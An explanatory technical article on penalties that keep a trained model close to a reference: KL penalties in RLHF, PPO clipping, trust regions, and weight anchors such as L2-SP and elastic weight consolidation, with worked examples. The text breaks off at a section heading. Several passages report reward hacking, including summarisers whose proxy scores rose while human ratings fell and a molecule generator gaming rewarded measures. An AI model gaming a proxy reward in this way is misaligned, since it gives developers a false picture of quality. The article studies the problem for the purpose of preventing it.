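# Penalties that hold a trained model close to a reference: how they work and what they guarantee

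## What is an anchoring penalty, and what can a model be anchored to?

An anchoring penalty is a term in a training objective that grows as the model moves away from a reference, such as an earlier version of itself. Developers add it when they want training to improve a model in one respect and leave the rest mostly unchanged. The best-known use is in training chatbots.

A language model can first learn to write passable answers by imitating answers written by people. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token according to those probabilities, and repeats this until the answer ends. The rule that turns the text so far into probabilities is the *policy*, and the full sequence of tokens in one answer is a *trajectory*. For a robot, the policy gives probabilities to movements, and the trajectory is the sequence of positions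 and movements in one attempt at a task.

The developers now want better answers, but they cannot pay people to grade millions of them. Instead, they have people compare answers to thousands of questions, and they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, called the *reward*. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

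The reward model only approximates what people want, so its score is a *proxy reward*. A policy can score well on this proxy while doing badly on the real goal, which is called *reward hacking*. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a mild case. At one stage, many of the paper's chatbots recommended therapy or professional help to users who voiced any displeasure. The training had pushed too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

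An anchoring penalty is one defence. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developers save a frozen copy of the chatbot, called the *reference model*. During training, the penalty reduces the policy's reward for any departure from this model.

### Reward minus strength times distance

Nearly every method of this kind fits one template:

maximise E[ reward ] − β · D(policy, reference)

Here E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, D is some measure of how far the policy has moved, and β is the *penalty strength*, a number that the developers choose. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, describes one choice of D as the most popular in RLHF as of 2026: the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the current policy to the reference. Writing x for the question, y for the answer, π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the objective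 becomes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

and the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all possible answers y.

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability for each answer to the reference model's, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a plain one and a flattering one. The reference model gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the flattering one 10%. After some training, the policy gives each half the time. The flattering answer is now five times as probable as under the reference model, and ln 5 is about 1.61. The plain answer is five ninths as probable, and ln(5/9) is about −0.59. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

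That figure is the *reverse KL*, which averages over samples from the trained policy. The *forward KL* averages over samples from the reference and inverts the ratios, which gives 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats. Because the two directions can give different values, KL is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one. If the policy stops giving the flattering answer altogether, the reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, but the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL becomes infinite when the policy gives some probability to an answer that the reference never gives.

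The strength β sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Let the reward model award 1 point for flattery and 0 for plainness. Going from 10% to 50% flattery then raises the average reward by 0.4. With β = 0.1 the penalty costs 0.05 and the move pays; with β = 1 it costs 0.51 and the move does not. (For any β, an exact formula gives the best balance.)

Nobody can sum over every answer a real chatbot might give. In practice the training program samples an answer from the policy, computes the log-ratio for that one answer, and subtracts it from the reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward as

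R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The log-ratio for a single answer can be negative, as it is for the plain answer above, and the answer then gets a small bonus. Only the true average can never be negative. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Developers can therefore apply the penalty token by token, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

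### Four things to hold in place

The KL penalty acts on **output probabilities**. It compares what two models are likely to write and is indifferent to how they compute it:

β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

A second option is to anchor the **weights**, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. If θ stands for the list of current weights and θ_ref for the weights of the reference, the usual penalty is the squared distance between them:

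λ · ‖θ − θ_ref‖² = λ · Σ (θ_i − θ_ref,i)²

Like β, λ sets the strength of a penalty, and it is the customary symbol for squared penalties. A model can be close to its reference in weights but not in behaviour, or the reverse. A small change to a sensitive weight can alter the outputs a lot, while swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves the outputs exactly the same.

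Between weights and outputs lie the **activations**, the vectors that a network computes on its way from input to output. Writing h_k(x) for the vector at layer k on input x, the penalty is

λ · Σ ‖h_k(x) − h_k,ref(x)‖², summed over chosen layers k and averaged over chosen inputs x.

Both choices matter, since the formula says nothing about layers or inputs outside them.

Engineers who work on control problems more often anchor the **state of the system** that the policy acts on: the temperature of a room, the position of a drone. The reference is then a target state and not a model:

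λ · Σ ‖s_t − s_goal‖², summed over the time steps t of a trajectory.

If the penalty is the square of a room's deviation from a target of 20 degrees, an hour at 23 degrees adds the same penalty as nine hours at 21. The penalty is on the room's temperature, which depends on the weather as well as the policy, so a sensible policy can incur a large penalty on a cold day. Any policy that keeps the room at 20 incurs none, even if it does so in a strange way.

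### Penalties, hard limits and small steps

A penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the reference, but the policy can still move any distance if the added reward outweighs the penalty, and the developers find out how far it moved only after training. The alternative is to set a hard limit and maximise the reward subject to D ≤ δ, where δ is the largest distance allowed. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), known as TRPO, starts from a penalised objective and then replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and the new policy at each update. In its strict form, the limit holds in every state. The practical algorithm limits only the average over states, so a policy can satisfy it and still change sharply in a few of them.

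Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that TRPO uses a limit, even though its theory supports a penalty, because no single β works well across different problems or even throughout one training run. As a compromise, one version of their algorithm adjusts β during training so that the penalty behaves roughly like a limit. It doubles β when an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halves β when the update moves it less than the target distance divided by 1.5.

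"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" introduced *clipping*, the method PPO is best known for, which is easy to confuse with an anchor to a reference model. PPO collects a batch of trajectories with the current policy and then takes several training steps on that batch. For each action, it tracks the ratio of the action's new probability to its probability when the batch was collected. Clipping removes any gain in the objective from pushing this ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. For the next batch, PPO uses the updated policy as the new point of comparison.

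Clipping limits the size of each update but not the total drift. If an action's probability rose by a factor of 1.2 at every update, it would be about six times higher after ten updates, even though each update stayed inside the clipping band. The probability ratio can also leave the band within an update. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further out, but nothing pulls it back, and training on other samples can still push it further. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) therefore calls the constraint heuristic.

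Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that the gradient of the clipped objective equals that of a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the clipping band. The two versions gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks. The main difference between clipping and the chatbot's KL penalty is therefore the reference, which is the policy from one batch ago for clipping and the model from before reinforcement learning for the chatbot's penalty.

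RLHF commonly uses both, and they can conflict. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy must then stay near both its starting point and its current position, and that the overlap between these two regions shrinks as training proceeds. The paper tests a blend of two KL penalties, one towards each point. On a helpfulness task judged by another language model, answers from the model trained with standard PPO beat the starting model's 81% of the time. The blend raised this to 88% without clipping and 90% with it.

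### Where the practice came from, and what it is for

The idea predates chatbots. In KL control, a branch of optimal control theory, an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied this to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy as the prior, and then used reinforcement learning to teach another copy some rules of melody. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost nothing. A comparison model trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the original network assigned its notes probabilities about as low as those of random notes.

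*Sequence Tutor* also gives an early example of a failure that an anchor did not prevent. In a second experiment, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules, and the anchored model increasingly wrote simple ones with a lot of carbon. These scored well on several of the rewarded measures, but a broader rating of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Carbon was already very probable under the prior, so writing more of it raised the KL only slightly.

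Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, a general-purpose language model, using a reward learned from human comparisons. The model was trained to continue passages in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation in 2020 with much larger models, and in 2022 InstructGPT and Bai and colleagues' chatbots extended the penalty to general assistants. The penalty serves three purposes across this work.

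One purpose of the penalty is to limit reward hacking. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences". A reward model is trained on only certain kinds of text, and Stiennon and colleagues wanted the policy to keep writing text of those kinds. They trained summarising models at a range of values of β and had people judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from the reference, people liked the summaries less while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

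Another purpose is to preserve what the reference model already does well, including its general skills and its safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. In the GPT-2 experiments on continuing a passage, people judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without it, the model continued very different passages with the same string of words, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, so the model had to stay close to real language and not just vary its output. Even with a KL penalty, InstructGPT got worse at standard language tests, which its developers countered by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

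A model can stay fluent while behaving badly, as a bug during the GPT-2 work showed. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still held the model close to natural language. Human raters had given sexually explicit text the lowest marks, so the model learned to write it fluently whatever the prompt.

The remaining purpose is to stabilise training. Stiennon and colleagues note that the KL term keeps the policy exploring and makes it less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer. Limiting each update also helps. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured scores of −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, 0.82 with the best clipping setting, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty.

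It is harder to say how much the anchor to the starting model contributes in a given system. Bai and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points of reward. A 0.1-point difference shifts a predicted preference between two answers from 50% to about 52.5%. They suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary. Most RLHF still includes it, but Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists several 2026 agent-training recipes that omit it.

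## How does the penalty shape the behaviour that training settles on?

During training, the reward pushes the model away from the reference and the penalty pulls it back. Given enough time, the model settles where another small step away from the reference would add as much to the penalty as to the reward. When the penalty is squared distance or KL, that point has an exact formula.

### Squared distance: part of the way to the new optimum

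Take a model with a single adjustable number θ, which starts at the reference value θ0. The new training data favour another value, θ*, and the training loss grows with the squared distance from it. With the penalty added, training minimises

½h(θ − θ*)² + ½λ(θ − θ0)²

Here h is the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from θ*. (The halves cancel the 2s that differentiation produces. For a penalty written without the half, replace λ by 2λ in what follows.) At the minimum the slope is zero:

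h(θ − θ*) + λ(θ − θ0) = 0

Solving for the distance moved gives

θ − θ0 = h/(h + λ) · (θ* − θ0)

The model therefore moves the fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to the new optimum. With λ = 1, it moves 90% of the way if h = 9 and 9% if h = 0.1.

The penalty prevents less of the possible reduction in loss than those percentages suggest. If the new optimum is one unit from the reference, the starting loss is 4.5 in the steep case and 0.05 in the shallow one. Moving 90% of the way removes 99% of the steep loss, while moving 9% of the way removes 17% of the shallow loss. Training therefore makes the changes that reduce the loss most and leaves out most of the others.

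A network has many weights, and their effects on the loss interact. Close to an optimum, though, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the problem reduces to the one-number case along each axis of the bowl. Ghodsi, in *Deep Learning*, works this out for weight decay, the squared penalty whose reference is zero for every weight. The penalty multiplies the solution along each axis by h_i/(h_i + λ), where h_i is the curvature along that axis. The sum of these fractions is the effective number of parameters. For two axes with curvatures 9 and 0.1, and λ = 1, the sum is 0.99, so the penalised model has about as much freedom to fit the new data as a model with one free weight.

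Now suppose that the reward has no optimum and simply rises by g for every unit of θ. Training maximises gθ − ½λ(θ − θ0)², and the balance is at

θ − θ0 = g/λ

With λ = 1, a reward slope g of 0.5 moves the model half a unit, and a slope of 50 moves it 50 units. The penalty therefore affects where the model settles but sets no fixed limit on how far it can move. Where it settles, the reward gained is g²/λ and the penalty is half that, however far the model has moved.

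A squared penalty is very small close to the reference. At a distance of 0.01 with λ = 1, it is only 0.00005, so even a slight slope in the reward moves the model a little. The model stays exactly at its reference only if the reward is flat there.

### KL: the reference reweighted by the reward

Written out for a single question, the KL-penalised objective is a sum over the possible answers y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

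with the probabilities summing to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) spells out the textbook derivation. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so the derivative of J with respect to π(y) must be the same constant c for every answer:

r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β = c

Rearranging gives ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives

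π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

In words, the optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The formula also has a proof without calculus, set out by Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Rewrite the formula as r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z and substitute this into J. The reference terms cancel, leaving

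J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is zero between identical distributions and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. The proof requires Z to be finite, which holds whenever there are finitely many answers or the rewards have an upper limit. Dymetman traces the result to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

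Suppose a question has three possible answers. The reference gives A with probability 0.90, B with 0.099 and C with 0.001, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 5. At β = 1 the weights are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.099 × 2.72 = 0.27 and 0.001 × 148 = 0.15. Dividing by their sum, 1.32, gives new probabilities of 0.68, 0.20 and 0.11.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 5) | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
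|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 2.61 | 2.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 4.69 | 6.21 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 leaves A as the usual answer. Halving it again to 0.5 makes the policy give C 93% of the time, although the reference gave it only once in a thousand times. The change is abrupt because the multiplier for C grows exponentially with 1/β, from 148 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.5. C overtakes A once β falls below 0.735, where 5/β equals ln 900, because the reference gave A 900 times as often as C.

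The last two columns show the balance between reward and penalty. When β falls from 1 to 0.7, the average reward rises by 1.84 and the KL by 2.30 nats, a gain of 0.8 points per nat. At the optimum for any β, the average reward rises with KL at a rate of exactly β points per nat.

Like the squared penalty, the KL penalty puts no hard limit on how far the policy can move from the reference. If the policy gives C every time, the KL is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, which is the maximum in this example. Always giving an answer ten times rarer than C would add only 2.3 nats. Because the penalty grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity while reward counts in full, a large enough reward can make any answer dominant if the reference gives it at all.

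The same arithmetic applies when a program checks each answer and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, as in much current training on mathematics and code. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *GIST* that an incorrect answer gets exp(−1/β) times the weight of a correct one. If the reference succeeds 1% of the time, the optimum succeeds 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

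### Ties, zeros and near-zeros

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) identify two consequences for diversity. The first is that small differences in reward become huge differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.001, the strength that Bai and colleagues used, a reward 0.01 points higher than another answer's multiplies an answer's probability relative to that other answer by about 22,000, so the exact optimum puts almost all its probability on a single answer.

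If two correct answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays as it was in the reference, whatever the value of β. A correct method that the reference used nine times as often as an equally correct alternative remains nine times as common. To even them out, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of the rarer good answers. The ratio formula gives the size of the bonus, which for this pair at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22 points. In their experiments on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this change increased diversity without lowering quality.

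However, a stronger tilt towards reward can also increase variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the chance that two sampled answers are the same. In the three-answer example, this chance is 0.82 for the reference. It falls to 0.52 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 0.7 because the policy moves away from a single dominant answer, then rises to 0.87 at β = 0.5 as another answer becomes dominant.

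An answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at the optimum, since zero times any exponential is zero. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this from the penalty, because giving such an answer any probability makes the KL infinite, while copying the reference makes it zero. If every answer the reference can give to a question earns the same reward, such as zero, the optimum for that question is therefore the reference unchanged.

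*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy cannot be optimal if it gives zero probability to an answer that the reference sometimes gives. Restoring a small enough amount of that probability lowers the KL penalty by more than it can lower the reward. This matters for safety because, with finite rewards, the penalised optimum makes bad answers rarer but never removes them. At β = 1, an answer whose reward is 10 points below the others becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to them. If the reference gives such answers 1% of the time, the optimum still gives one in roughly every two million answers.

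Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. Their final step, usually a softmax, gives every token some positive probability, so nearly every string of text is possible in principle. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) therefore distinguishes what a model can produce in theory from what appears in a realistic number of samples. Training can raise an answer's probability from negligible to noticeable without making any impossible answer possible. The zero-stays-zero result therefore does not show that a trained chatbot will write only what its reference was seen to write.

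### The optimum as Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to give the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the KL optimum has the same form. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) stands in for the probability of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. A probability cannot exceed 1, so their derivation assumes that rewards are never positive. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them meets this condition and leaves π* unchanged.

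Perfect training gives the same distribution as drawing answers from the reference and keeping each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the answer's reward and r_max is the highest reward. For the three answers above at β = 1, this filter keeps 0.7% of the As, 1.8% of the Bs and all the Cs. Out of 100,000 draws, about 606 As, 181 Bs and 100 Cs remain, which gives the 68%, 20% and 11% in the table.

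In some cases the Bayesian reading is literal. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive, and β = 1, then π* is exactly the reference's distribution over answers, given that the answer is inoffensive. The reading also explains why the penalty is there. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers, even if the reward is a perfect measure of quality. Korbak's forum post, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model that earned 1 point for any text containing the word "Paris". Repeating the word earned nothing more, but the unpenalised model ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could. Under the penalised optimum, texts containing "Paris" would keep their relative frequencies from the reference, so most would be ordinary sentences.

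The Bayesian account does not, however, justify any particular choice of β. Halving β squares every factor exp(r/β), which amounts to counting the same evidence twice, and Bayes' theorem gives no reason to prefer one number of counts over another. Korbak and colleagues accept that their account offers little guidance on such settings. It also does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues found, reward during training grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL.

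Whether the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity, as they claim, also depends on β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the model towards collapse, and that the KL term only opposes this push. When β is small compared with the differences in reward, the posterior itself puts nearly all its probability on a single answer.

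Commenters on the forum post also disagreed about whether the reference should serve as a prior. One wrote that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". On this view, people usually want the best answer, and should reward variety directly if they want varied answers. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether an answer is true, and that staying close to existing data then guards against optimising for bad feedback. A further reply attributed the disagreement to different views of what the model is for. If it is a decision-maker, closeness to human text is only a means to an end, but if it is meant to represent human knowledge, that closeness may be valuable in itself.

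The formula holds for any reference and any reward, so it does not determine whether the resulting behaviour is good. If a reward model gives the same score to true answers and convincing false ones, the update favours both equally.

### For small changes, KL is a squared distance

The two penalties look unrelated, but for small changes KL turns into a squared distance. Let the weights move from θ to θ + Δ, and expand the logarithm of the new probabilities in powers of Δ. The first-order term averages to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and a gain for some answers is a loss for others. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) carries the expansion through to the first term that survives:

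KL( π_θ ‖ π_θ+Δ ) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights. For a single weight, F is the average of (d ln π/dθ)² over samples from the policy, and the formula becomes ½FΔ². To second order in Δ, forward and reverse KL are equal.

The earlier choice between a plain and a flattering answer can be used to check the approximation. If the adjustable number is the probability p of flattery, F is 1/(p(1 − p)). For a rise in p from 10% to 12%, the approximation gives a reverse KL of ½ × 0.02²/0.09, or 0.0022 nats, and the exact value is 0.0021. For a rise from 50% to 52%, it gives only 0.0008, because the same two points are a smaller proportional change. For a rise from 10% to 50%, it gives 0.89 nats but the exact value is 0.51, so the approximation holds only near the reference.

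Close to the reference, a KL penalty of strength β behaves like a squared penalty with βF in place of λ, so a weight moves the fraction h/(h + βF) of the way to its new optimum. A weight that strongly affects the outputs barely moves, while one with no effect on them moves freely. The plain squared penalty restrains both equally. For this reason, elastic weight consolidation, a method for preserving old skills, scales its penalty on each weight by an estimate of F.

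For one common kind of policy, the match is exact at any distance. A robot's policy often outputs an average movement μ and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ. If the policy and the reference use the same σ, the log-ratio for a movement a is ((a − μ_ref)² − (a − μ)²)/(2σ²). Averaged over the policy's own movements, the first square comes to σ² + (μ − μ_ref)² and the second to σ², which leaves

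KL = (μ − μ_ref)² / (2σ²)

The penalty for a shift depends heavily on the noise, as *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) illustrates. Moving the average by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.02 nats when σ is 0.5, but 50 nats when σ is 0.01. With little noise, the movements before and after the shift hardly overlap, so the KL is large even if the robot would end up in nearly the same place.

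*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the formula in a method that trains a network to adjust the random noise from which a generative model starts. The intended KL penalty cannot be computed directly, so the method penalises an upper bound on the KL, which is the average squared size of the adjustment divided by 2σ².

The Gaussian case also connects the section's two solutions. If the reward rises by g for each unit increase in a, multiplying a Gaussian reference with variance σ² by exp(ga/β) gives another Gaussian with the same variance and a mean shifted by gσ²/β. This equals the earlier displacement g/λ when λ = β/σ².

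### What a finite training run reaches

All these formulas describe the end point of perfect optimisation, and a real run can miss it in several ways. One is simply to stop early. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, solved an idealised version of training in which the policy follows the steepest path, with distance measured by Fisher information. Starting from the reference, the policy after training time t is

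π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) · (1 − e^(−βt))/β )

Throughout training, the policy has the same form as the optimum, but the multiplier on the reward starts at 0 and approaches 1/β only in the limit. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the multiplier reaches 1 at t = 1.39. A run that stops there produces C 11% of the time, the same as the optimum for β = 1, whereas the optimum for β = 0.5 produces C 93% of the time.

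Early in training, the multiplier is close to t, so β hardly matters. With β = 0.001, the multiplier reaches 1 at t = 1.0005, compared with t = 1 without a penalty, and gets halfway to its final value of 1,000 only at t = 693. A short run with a weak penalty therefore stays near its reference because the run is short. Real training follows this path only loosely, but the calculation fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that their penalty might be unnecessary, and a comment on the forum post that PPO's limit on each update can replace the KL penalty when training changes a policy only slightly.

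A run also learns only from the answers it samples. C starts with a probability of 0.001, so the first 100 samples miss it about 90% of the time, and the first 1,000 miss it 37% of the time. Until C is sampled, the rewards carry no information about it, and at β = 0.5 the best balance between the other two answers is 55% A and 45% B.

A further gap arises because the derivation sets the probability of each answer to each question separately, whereas a network uses one set of weights for all of them and may be unable to represent π*. In that case, the result depends on the training method. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) compares maximising the penalised reward with fitting the log-ratios by least squares. Both methods have π* as their ideal solution, but they can settle on different policies if the network cannot represent it.

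An unwanted result may therefore come from the objective or from the training run. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides a model's excess repetition, relative to human answers, into two parts. One part comes from limited data, an inflexible network and incomplete optimisation, and can shrink as these improve. The other is the repetition of π* itself, which better training does not reduce.

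Developers can use samples to test how close a run is to the optimum, where the penalised reward r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) is the same for every answer to a question. In the example at β = 1, it is 0.28 for A, B and C. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a training method on this condition, which holds for answers sampled from any policy, including an older version of the model.

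The value of the objective is a much weaker test of how close a policy is to the optimum, π*. Dymetman's proof shows that a policy's J falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL from π*. A shortfall of 0.05 points therefore means a KL of 0.05 nats at β = 1, but 50 nats at β = 0.001, where two runs with nearly equal scores can behave very differently.

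## What changes when the anchor is on weights or internal activations?

A penalty on weights or activations restricts behaviour only indirectly, because it acts on the values used to compute the outputs, whereas a KL penalty acts on the outputs themselves. Researchers developed weight and activation penalties mainly for *fine-tuning*, in which a network that has learned from a large dataset trains further on a smaller one and may lose old abilities as it gains new ones.

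### Pulling weights back to where they started

The usual penalty in fine-tuning was once weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so away from the values that earlier training had found. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, replaced zero with the starting values. They called the penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

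½λ · Σ (θ_i − θ_0,i)² + ½μ · Σ v_j²

The second term is ordinary weight decay on v, the weights of a new final layer. A network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 general categories needs a new final layer to tell 120 dog breeds apart, and that layer has no pretrained values to use as a reference.

Accuracy on the dog breeds was 81.4% with weight decay and 85.1% with L2-SP. Li and colleagues then put the old final layer back and retested the network on its original task, where it had scored 76.7% before fine-tuning. Accuracy on that task had fallen by 14.1 percentage points with weight decay and by 4.7 with L2-SP. The anchor therefore helped on both tasks. A small dataset leaves many weights poorly determined, and for those the starting value is a better default than zero.

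They also tried penalising the absolute distance |θ_i − θ_0,i|. Unlike the squared penalty, this one keeps its full slope up to the reference, so a weight should stay exactly where it was unless the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to that weight is larger than λ in magnitude. In practice this version did worse, which they attributed to the sudden change of slope at the reference, where training starts.

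### Weighting each parameter by its importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced, scales the squared penalty on each weight by that weight's Fisher information F_i, measured on the old task:

½λ · Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Here θ_A is the set of weights at the end of the old task.

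Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both at 0 after the old task. The new task's loss is ½(a + b − 2)², which is zero whenever a + b = 2. The old task's loss is sensitive to a (F = 10) and barely sensitive to b (F = 0.1), so close to the optimum it rises by ½(10a² + 0.1b²).

The plain penalty weights a and b equally, and setting the slopes to zero gives a = b = 2/(2 + λ). With Fisher weighting, the same step gives 10λa = 0.1λb, so b moves 100 times as far as a.

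| Penalty | a | b | New-task loss | Rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| plain, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 2.24 |
| plain, λ = 9.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Fisher-weighted, λ = 1 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Raising λ in the plain penalty protects the old task equally well, but then the model learns little of the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly, while EWC let it learn the second task and keep the first. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. The total never reached 1 out of 10 until they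 added EWC, which let the network learn several games, though its total was still lower than that of ten networks trained on one game each.

The shortfall may be partly due to EWC's crude Fisher estimate, which keeps a single number for each weight and ignores how weights act together. Suppose the old task depends only on the sum a + b, with a Fisher information of 1 for each weight. Raising both weights by 1 increases the old loss by ½ × 2², or 2, but the EWC penalty at λ = 1 is only 1. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the old loss unchanged, but the penalty is still 1.

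Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the estimate by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise aimed mostly at weights with low Fisher information did less damage than equal noise everywhere, so the estimate was informative. But noise confined to weights with no effect according to the estimate did as much damage as the low-Fisher noise, so the estimate was overconfident about which weights were safe to change.

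The weighting also matters less in some settings. In Li and colleagues' dog-breed test, Fisher-weighted L2-SP lost 4.2 points on the old task, compared with 4.7 for plain L2-SP, and the two scored the same on the new task. Both tasks used ordinary photographs, so the network probably had less to relearn than it would with images whose pixels had been shuffled.

Implementations of EWC differ in how they compute F. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways on a series of image-recognition tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation, and 84.6% with an exact calculation on only 500 old examples. It was 83.4% with a common shortcut that combines the gradients of many examples before squaring them, so that gradients of opposite sign cancel. On an easier series, all five did about equally well at their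 best settings, but the shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method. A λ copied from another paper may therefore give a penalty of a very different strength if that paper computed F differently.

### Keeping activations close on the same inputs

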